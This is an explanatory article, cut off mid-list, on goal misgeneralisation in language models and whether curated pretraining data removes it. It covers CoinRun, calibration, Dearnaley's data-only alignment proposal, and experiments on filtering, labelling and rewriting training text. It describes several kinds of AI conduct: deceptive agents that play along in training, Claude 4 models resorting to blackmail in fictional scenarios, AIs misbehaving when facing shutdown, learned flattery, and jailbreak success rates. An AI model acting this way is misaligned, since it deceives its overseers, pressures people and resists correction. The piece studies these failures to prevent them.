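# Goal misgeneralisation in pretrained models without reinforcement learning, and whether high-quality training data removes it

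## What goal misgeneralisation is, and what changes without reinforcement learning

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed the term. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated the failure experimentally, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to cover any learning system. People have discussed the problem informally since at least 2016.

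Most of the early examples of goal misgeneralisation came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that raises the probability of outputs that received a high score. Developers first train large language models to predict text, and some writers on AI safety hope that a model trained only this way, on well-chosen text, would largely avoid the problem.

### How developers train a language model

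A language model is a neural network, that is, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has the objective in this form, which training makes as large as possible:

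$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a text drawn from the corpus D, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for all the tokens before it. Reversing the sign and averaging the sum over tokens gives the cross-entropy loss. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens in the corpus, not on any text the model might write or the consequences of writing it.

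The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Shah and colleagues reprint an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 wrote four similar questions, as though continuing a list.

Developers therefore train further. Leading models now go through midtraining, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). Midtraining is a late stage of the same predictive training, on a smaller and better selected body of text. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It is also predictive training, on a small set of chosen examples, each typically an instruction followed by a good response. Only the response tokens count towards the loss.

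In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a rater scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The rater can be a second model fitted to human preferences, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play it. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and zero for everything else. The levels varied, so the agent could not memorise a route and had to learn to jump and dodge in general, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

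The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour in every training level, so both had earned the same reward.

To find out more exactly what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through and kept going every time, which fits "move right" better than "move to the wall". Shah and colleagues repeated the basic experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. Its average reward hardly changed, since it collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

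Small changes to the training levels reduced the problem, though both teams already knew which feature to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In the replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

### The definition

Shah and colleagues start from the standard account of learning. A training algorithm selects one function from a large family, with one function for each setting of the parameters, based on its score on the training data. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well in training but behave differently in some new situation. Which one training produces then depends on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner more likely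 to arrive at one of several functions that fit the data equally well. The risk that the two settings behave differently grows when new examples come from outside the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to be drawn.

That much describes any failure to generalise. Two further definitions pick out the failures that involve a goal:

- A model is *capable* of a task in a given situation if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. Writing a better prompt counts as tuning, and so does fine-tuning on a little data.
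- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model already performs the corresponding task well in that situation, with no tuning at all.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new situation has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not depend on reward, and it applies whether or not the model internally represents a goal or desires to reach it.

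One of their illustrations involves neither reinforcement learning nor a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it searches for weights that put Alice's choices on top. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3: she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2, the weights of someone who enjoys expensive night flights. Working out the scores shows why the data could not rule this out:

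| Flights on offer | Score with Alice's real weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| **First booking** | | |
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| **Second booking** | | |
| Cost 8, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

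Both sets of weights reproduce both of Alice's choices, because each time the only non-stop flight happened to leave at night. On a later booking, the assistant picks the flight Alice would like least. It is capable of picking the best one, since changing its weights would be enough. Every training example was correct and recorded Alice's own decision. More examples of the same kind, however carefully checked, would leave the ambiguity in place. But a single example in which Alice chose a cheap daytime flight over an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would rule out the learned weights.

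The definition is imprecise, since Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and set no limit on how much tuning counts as quick. Langosco and colleagues have a stricter test for reinforcement learning. They compare how probable the observed behaviour is under a mixture of agents that pursue rewards and under a mixture of "devices", fixed rules with no objective. If the behaviour is more probable under the agents but the reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, though, and they consider goals and capabilities hard to distinguish in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers.

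Shah and colleagues do apply their looser definition there. They cite an image classifier whose training pictures of wolves all contained snow, and which then labelled any picture with snow in it "wolf". Calling snow detection a goal stretches the everyday meaning of the word, but the example has the same structure as CoinRun. Of the two definitions, only the behavioural one is practical to apply to a large base model.

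### Incompetence and faulty scores

In capability misgeneralisation, the simpler failure, a trained system loses its competence in a new situation. Shah and colleagues produced both this and goal misgeneralisation in one agent. They had trained it by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it did by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner through repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. For comparison, an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

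Making a model more capable does not by itself correct goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that an agent that plans with a more accurate model of the world will fail less often through incompetence, but if it has the wrong goal, it will also plan more competently towards that goal.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from faulty specification, in which the system scores well because the score favours behaviour that the designers do not want. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly once the coin had moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, and they can be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered the question about the grocery store with detailed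 advice on stealing. This may be goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the training contained few harmful requests, so that "be informative" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they might have preferred this answer, which would make the specification faulty. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

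A similar distinction applies to predictive training. If a corpus is full of threats and a base model writes a threat, the model has predicted well. The fault lies in the text its developers chose, and an obvious response is to remove the threats. But if every document shows acceptable behaviour and the model generalises from them in a way nobody wanted, there is no offending document to remove. There is a strong case that high-quality data solves the first problem, but much more evidence is needed to show that it solves the second.

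### Prediction on its own

Without reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs are not scored, so training does not push it to find outputs that please a flawed rater. But θ₁ and θ₂ both remain possible. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation: the training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak, since almost every real problem meets them. A large text corpus certainly has the variety. When both conditions are met, inductive bias determines whether the failure happens. Shah and colleagues observed it in DeepMind's Gopher, a language model trained without reinforcement learning, which asked its user needless questions after a prompt with ten worked examples. They warn that they designed many of their cases to show the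 effect, so the collection is poor evidence of how common it is.

Without reinforcement learning, it is also less clear whose goal is in question. The pretraining score measures only how accurately the model predicts text. A developer who wants an honest assistant can steer a base model towards honesty only by choosing its training text and by conditional generation, which means sampling from the model after fixing part of the text, such as a prompt. The same base model can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter, and each such character is called a persona. A goal that appears in the output may belong to the persona and disappear with the next prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona.

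Leading systems are trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic aligns its Claude models with synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and varied reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI states in the *GPT-5.5* system card that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The largest model in the open *K2-Horizon* family (2026) went through 8.6 days of supervised fine-tuning and 4.7 days of reinforcement learning after its predictive stages.

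The base model still matters to such systems, because later training starts from it and may not cover everything. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios that gave them tools, and their safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think that such gaps were largely responsible, because in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model relied on expectations about AI behaviour from its pretraining text. Further predictive training on suitable documents improved those expectations, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained* objects that this reinforcement learning was for harmlessness only, which is the kind least likely to undo the improvement.

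There are also proposals to drop reinforcement learning as a means of alignment altogether and put the effort into the training text, as *The Best Way to Align an LLM* recommends. How far such a plan can go depends on three questions:

1. Does training by prediction avoid goal misgeneralisation, or does the problem return in another form?
2. When a base model can produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour, what can still go wrong as a prompt or a quality label selects between them?
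3. What would a guarantee have to establish before anyone could rely on it for a system more capable than the people whose writing it learned from?

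## Why predictive training may reproduce the behaviour in its data

The hope that prediction alone can produce a well-behaved model comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when a model gives each text exactly the probability it has in the training distribution. A model close to that minimum should therefore show good behaviour about as often as it appears in the data, at least in situations that resemble the data.

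### The minimum of the loss

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the training distribution, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The loss is the average of −log q(x) over texts from p. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log p(x)]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

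The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It does not depend on the model. The second part is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is never negative. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which is an equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] - 1 \le 0$$

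The last step holds because the model's probabilities add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only when q = p, so the loss has a single minimum, at the data distribution.

A language model predicts one token at a time, and the probability it assigns to a text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the ones before it. The loss on the whole text is therefore the sum of the token losses, so the result applies to long passages of behaviour as well as to single words.

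In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Roger Dearnaley illustrates the consequence with a training set that is 99% good and 1% bad. If nothing in the context indicates which kind of behaviour comes next, a model that gives bad behaviour a probability of b has an average loss of −0.99 ln(1 − b) − 0.01 ln b nats.

| Probability the model gives to bad behaviour | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.092 |
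| 0.1% | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.059 |
| 10% | 0.127 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

The lowest possible loss, 0.056, is the entropy of the data. If the model gave bad behaviour a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite, because the data contains bad examples. Each training step moves against the slope of the loss. If the model represents the choice by the log-odds of bad behaviour, that slope is b − 0.01, where b is the probability of bad behaviour. At 10% the slope is 0.09, so a training step makes bad behaviour less likely. At 0.1% the slope is −0.009, so bad behaviour becomes more likely. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 1% from either side.

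However, a model's behaviour can differ from the data with little increase in loss. A model that behaves badly twice as often as the data has a loss only 0.003 nats above the minimum. Giving a small probability to behaviour that never occurs in the data also adds little to the loss. If every example were good, a model that gave bad behaviour a probability of 1% would have a loss only 0.01 nats above the minimum. A low loss is therefore good evidence that the model's behaviour is roughly right, but weak evidence about rare behaviour.

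### Evidence from calibration

Real training does not reach the exact minimum of the prediction loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. But they also explain why training should produce calibration, a weaker property, with much less data. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

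Their argument considers a simple change to the model, which multiplies the probability of every text above some threshold by a common factor and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. When the factor is 1, the size of the loss's slope with respect to it equals the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their total probability in the data. If the totals differ, some change in the factor lowers the loss, and a model flexible enough to approximate that change should already have learned it. OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 fit this account, since the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning.

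Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the idea from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They asked a model each question several times and used a second language model to reduce every reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated without having been trained for it. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not.

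The proposed mechanism is again that training makes improvements that are easy to learn. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to its most probable answer in those cases. To make that correction, it must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, which is harder when a long chain of reasoning comes first. The theory requires only that no easily learned change would improve the model, not that its parameters are the best possible. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument rigorously and support the rest with weaker theorems and experiments.

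This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic case, because it shows that predictive training can reproduce a property of the data at the level of meaning. The theory allows outputs to be sorted into any classes, so in principle these could be honest and dishonest replies. However, the experiments covered only questions with known answers, and a model can be calibrated on average without matching the data in each situation.

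The match between confidence and accuracy seems less reliable after fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Putting the questions into a chat format added another 2.7%. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports overconfidence after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers used. Instruction tuning can include reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning, so these comparisons do not show which of the two worsens calibration. But they are a reason not to assume that fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen dataset preserves the calibration a model learned from a large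 one.

### Prediction without a rater

Dearnaley's May 2025 argument concerns *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers intended. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of inner alignment. Dearnaley considers *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing the right objective, largely solvable because language models already learn a detailed picture of human values from text.

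His main argument contrasts predictive training with reinforcement learning, which he calls inherently adversarial because it also reinforces anything the rater scores too highly by mistake. Suppose a model gives honest answers 99% of the time and flattering ones 1% of the time, and a careless rater gives one point for honesty and two for flattery. A model that always flatters would get the highest average score. A predictor trained on the same answers without the scores would flatter about 1% of the time. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during reinforcement learning, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove the incentive to flatter.

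The danger is greatest when the learner produces the outputs that the rater scores, because training can shift those outputs towards the rater's mistakes, wherever they are. If developers use a fixed set of scored examples, only the mistakes in that set affect training, but the finished model may still produce outputs unlike those examples once people use it. Dearnaley expects these problems to get worse as models improve, because a rater without exploitable flaws would have to be much more intelligent than the learner, and no such rater exists for the most advanced models.

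Predictive training does not reward the model for enlarging a flaw in its data. The tools that filter and label the data need to work only on the documents in the training set, not on every output that a very capable learner might find. When a failure appears, developers can look for the documents that caused it, edit them and train again. They can first test the changes by fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining run.

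He therefore proposes to pretrain on clearly labelled examples of ordinary human behaviour and aligned AI behaviour, and then to use conditional generation to request the aligned AI behaviour. On this view, inner alignment reduces to curating data, which the field has long experience with.

A model that behaves well 99% of the time is not safe enough for every purpose. Dearnaley argues that even 90% would be enough to build on, because engineers know how to make reliable systems from less reliable parts. If independent runs are each right 90% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. This calculation assumes independence, but copies of one model have learned from the same data and may well make the same mistakes.

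The post's original title asked whether inner alignment was "Now a Solved Problem?" One commenter objected that "solved" should mean robust even for a superintelligence, and that goal misgeneralisation remains a problem even with very high-quality data. Dearnaley reworded the title to be more tentative. He has since written that the title was intentionally provocative, and that he sees a significant advance in inner alignment rather than a solution. In the original discussion, he was already proposing a more limited use, aligning research assistants of roughly human ability that would then help align their successors.

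### A predictor or an agent

A model whose behaviour matches the data could still be an agent with its own goals, one that predicts text well because doing so serves those goals. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that predictive training is less likely than other kinds of training to produce such an agent.

They consider several internal structures that a highly capable language model might have. They rule out some, such as an agent that cares only about a rough substitute for prediction like correct grammar, arguing that further training would replace it with something that predicts better. The remaining candidates include a model that simply predicts what its data source will show, an agent that tries to minimise its loss, and a deceptive agent that wants something unrelated to prediction but predicts well during training so that it can pursue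 its real goal later.

The argument depends on how much information it takes to specify each goal, given a good model of the world. A system with any of the candidate goals needs that model to predict well. Specifying "predict the next token" then takes very little additional information. Specifying "satisfy human preferences" takes much more, because the system must also identify what counts as a human preference and how to infer it from the facts.

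There are two standard accounts of how training could produce a deceptive agent, and both require the intended goal to be complicated:

- In the first, the model acquires a crude substitute goal early on. It then comes to understand what its training is for before training has corrected the substitute, and it begins to play along.
- In the second, training tends to find the simplest system that scores well, and a deceptive agent with a very simple long-term goal takes less information to specify than a system that really has the complicated intended goal.

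Prediction is about as simple as any goal a deceptive agent could have, so both accounts are weaker here than usual. Hubinger and colleagues add that pretraining does little to make a model learn about its own situation, which a deceptive agent would have to understand. The objective also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward a model for sacrificing accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

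They also describe several weaknesses in the argument. Predicting the next token requires some understanding of how the data was collected, a process they compare to a camera pointed at the world. The model has to extend its idea of this camera to unfamiliar cases, and a deceptive agent might be one of the simplest systems that does so plausibly. Simpler methods of data collection could help with this problem. Understanding its own situation will also eventually help a model predict better. Because people make long-term plans, a good predictor of people must contain the machinery for long-term planning, and later training could lead the model to use that machinery for its own purposes. They think reinforcement learning makes this particularly likely.

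They conclude that prediction poses the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, though not a trivial one. They base this on reasoning about how simple each goal is, and would prefer to confirm it by examining the inside of a network.

At the beginning of 2024, Evan Hubinger, the first author, estimated a 5–10% chance that pretraining at a large enough scale would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He lowered the estimate to 1–5% in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. He did so because of the 2023 argument and because models trained on a purely predictive loss had remained predictors through a great deal of scaling since then. He still sees some chance that this will change.

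These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and the record supports them only to a degree, because a deceptive agent would by definition predict well during training. They also cover only the failure in which pretraining creates a coherent misaligned system, and a model that is purely a predictor can still predict a malicious character. Hubinger's 2024 estimates were higher for the risks he associated with reinforcement learning: 10–15% for training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20–25% for training on long-term tasks in the world. He still considers the second of these the most concerning.

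### Conditions for a close match

The mathematical result describes an ideal learner. It assumes that the model can represent the training distribution, that training finds the right parameters, and that people use the model in contexts like those in the data.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple case in which the first condition fails. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", those two words are "out of". The model therefore makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time on average, however good its data. Modern networks use far more context, but they also have limits.

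Limited data cause errors even when every document is correct. Kalai and colleagues turn a base model into a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus terms that are small when the model is calibrated and there are far more possible errors than valid texts. The classifier must often be wrong when no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with strangers' birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

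An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Good behaviour is presumably more systematic than birthdays, so the 20% figure is little guide to how often a model would behave badly. But the theorem does show that flawless data does not guarantee a flawless model.

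The third condition also affects how to read Dearnaley's 1%. A language model predicts what comes next in a particular context, and bad behaviour is rarely spread evenly across contexts. Suppose that 2% of documents describe an AI that faces being shut down, that the AI behaves badly in half of them, and that every other document is good. The data are still 99% good overall, but an accurate predictor would behave badly in half of all shutdown scenarios and never anywhere else. The 1% average would therefore understate the risk for a user who created such a scenario.

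A commenter on Dearnaley's post also objected that asking a language model to act as a capable assistant or agent moves it somewhat away from its normal training distribution, so the proportions of good and bad text no longer predict its behaviour well. The commenter added that deliberately planted documents can have an effect far out of proportion to their number. Dearnaley replied that he knew the match between these proportions and behaviour was only approximate, but had not known that attackers could exploit this. He blamed unpredictable behaviour more on unusual prompts than on the model, and advised people who want predictable behaviour to avoid such prompts. He also accepts in the post that new kinds of moral problem will eventually arise, and that developers will have to retrain their models to deal with them.

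### Training on approved answers

Another commenter argued that training a model to predict answers people like will probably have much the same result as using reinforcement learning to reward it for such answers. Either method could teach the model to agree with people and flatter them.

There is mathematical support for this. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that supervised fine-tuning on selected examples maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a short proof. Let R(y) be 1 if an answer y is acceptable and 0 if not, let π₀ be the distribution that the example answers come from, and let π be the model in training. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of R over the model's own answers. Assuming that π₀ can produce every answer that π can,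 this average can be rewritten as an average over π₀. The inequality from earlier, in the form u ≥ 1 + log u, then gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} R(y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[R(y) \log \pi(y)] + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the supervised objective, the log probability of the acceptable answers. Raising it raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides have the same value and gradient at π = π₀, so the first small step of supervised training is the same as a step of reinforcement learning.

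Training on rewarded examples and reinforcement learning differ more as the model moves away from its starting point. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training on the rewarded examples alone is cross-entropy training towards a filtered distribution, in which each example counts in proportion to its reward. The model stops changing once it matches that distribution. For example, suppose that 10% of the answers in a collection are flattering, and that reviewers approve all of them but only half of the candid ones. Flattery then makes up about 18% of the approved answers, and a model that matches them will flatter about 18% of the time. This is nearly double the original rate, but far below the 100% that would earn the most approval.

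If the developers collect the new model's answers, filter them in the same way and train again, the odds of flattery double with each round. The rate is 31% after the second round, 64% after the fourth and more than 99% after the tenth. Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguish fine-tuning on ordinary text, which they consider basically continuous with pretraining, from fine-tuning on outputs selected for high reward, which they regard as essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

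Dearnaley's contrast therefore holds best for a fixed body of text that nobody selected for pleasing a reviewer. Most curation involves some selection of that kind, and a single round can shift the data towards flattery. Removing every flattering answer would correct the proportions, but the remaining answers might still both help and please the reader. A model could reproduce them perfectly whether its goal was to help or to please. Dearnaley acknowledges in a footnote that a model's goal might differ from the one its examples express while leading to the same behaviour throughout the training distribution.

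## What curated pretraining data has achieved in experiments

If a predictive model roughly reproduces the behaviour in its data, changing the data should improve its behaviour. Researchers have tried this on models ranging from one with 124 million parameters to the base models behind Anthropic's Claude. In each study, the best mixture of text greatly reduced unwanted behaviour. But some kinds of curation helped much more than others, and in one experiment, removing harmful text made the model less safe.

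### Ways to curate

Developers have four main ways to curate a training corpus:

- *Filtering* removes text that a classifier rates as harmful.
- *Rewriting* keeps the information in a harmful document but presents it differently, for example as a history lesson.
- *Labelling* keeps the original text and marks each passage as good or bad. Researchers call this conditional training, because the developers later generate text conditional on the good label.
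- *Adding synthetic documents* means having another language model write new text that shows the wanted behaviour.

In theory, filtering and labelling lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a classifier marks every passage as good or bad. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor that sees the good label will produce a passage x with the probability:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

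The term p(good | x) is 1 for passages the classifier accepts and 0 for all others. The result is the original distribution without the rejected passages, scaled up so that the probabilities add to 1. A perfect predictor trained only on the accepted passages would learn the same distribution. The advantage of labels is that the model can still learn language and facts from the rejected text.

The classifier's accuracy limits both methods. If 1% of passages are bad and the classifier catches 90% of them, bad passages still make up about 0.1% of the accepted text. A perfect predictor of that text would generate bad passages at the same rate, however long it trained.

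A small addition to a corpus can have a large effect because it changes the proportions within a particular context. Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus describes an AI facing shutdown, and the AI behaves badly in half of those documents. If developers add documents about AIs that accept shutdown, equal to 1% of the corpus, the share of shutdown documents in which the AI behaves badly falls from 50% to about 5%.

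### Labels and filters in small models

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several of these methods at a time when developers corrected language models almost entirely after pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke the language's style guide.

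An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. In conditional training, the researchers put a "good" marker before every segment that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. When generating text after training, they began each sample with the "good" marker. In filtering, they discarded the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the remaining ones to keep the amount of training constant.

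They then generated 4,096 samples from each model. The scorer's average toxicity probability was 0.0141 for text from the ordinary model and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering was also effective, and it beat conditional training on code style. But for personal information and code, filtering moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3 or its coding counterpart, a distance the researchers used as a rough measure of ability. Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning, which gave high-scoring segments more weight, improved the scores only slightly.

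Introducing feedback earlier in training gave better results in the test on personal information, where lower scores are better. The average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 when the researchers introduced feedback halfway through, and 0.0023 when they used it only for the last tenth.

An important weakness of these scores is that the same program labelled the training data and graded the results. If it missed some kind of offensive sentence, sentences of that kind would have received good labels in training and good scores in the test.

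Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT search for prompts that would make each model misbehave, with each round building on the most successful earlier prompts. Models trained with conditional training resisted these attacks much better than ordinarily trained models on toxicity and personal information. On personal information, the conditionally trained model's misbehaviour score after ten rounds was about the same as that of a model given labels only in fine-tuning after one round. Scores for every method that used feedback were still rising after ten rounds, with no clear plateau.

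The experiment showed that labels can let a model learn from text without imitating it. Deception may be harder to label than insults or email addresses, because a scorer can recognise those from a single sentence but may need the whole document, or facts outside it, to recognise deception. It is also unclear whether a quality label still selects the right behaviour on unfamiliar text.

### Rewriting harmful text

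In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined all four methods in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers, keeping the higher rating. Llama 3.1, a Meta language model, then rewrote moderately harmful pages in styles such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing more than 100 billion tokens of new text. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

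For the worst pages, rated 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lessons.

The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. To compare data mixtures, they measured it after the models had been instruction-tuned with safety examples and then fine-tuned further on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

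| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the result worse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but the filtered corpus was also narrower in other ways, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The result is compatible with the 2023 experiment, which found that filtering reduced offensive text, because a model may rarely produce harmful text unprompted but still comply when a user asks for it.

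The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam compared several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag. The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to about 8%, reflects both this procedure and the changes to the data. Teaching the tag only during instruction tuning was much less effective, with attack success at about 30% after the mathematics training.

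The claim that safety pretraining makes good behaviour robust has drawn criticism. The rates at each stage were:

| Model | Base model | After safety tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues describe the rate's increase after the mathematics training as marginal for the safety-pretrained models, but it returned to 80% of its original level without SafeBeam and 72% with it, compared with 88% for the ordinary model. Critics therefore see the main benefit as a lower starting level rather than greater resistance to fine-tuning. They also point out that, before any further training, ordinary safety tuning reduced the rate far more than safety pretraining did. Dearnaley broadly accepts the point about robustness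 but finds the results encouraging because the safety-pretrained models did better at every stage.

This criticism seems right about the numbers, and it makes the starting level more important. If later training can undo most of a model's safety tuning, the base model's behaviour partly determines how the model behaves afterwards.

### Adding examples of well-behaved AI systems

The two earlier studies dealt mainly with harmful content. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether descriptions of AI systems in the training data affect how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and their colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Each full run cost about $35,000.

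They compared four main versions of the corpus:

- The unfiltered corpus contained the usual amount of writing about AI.
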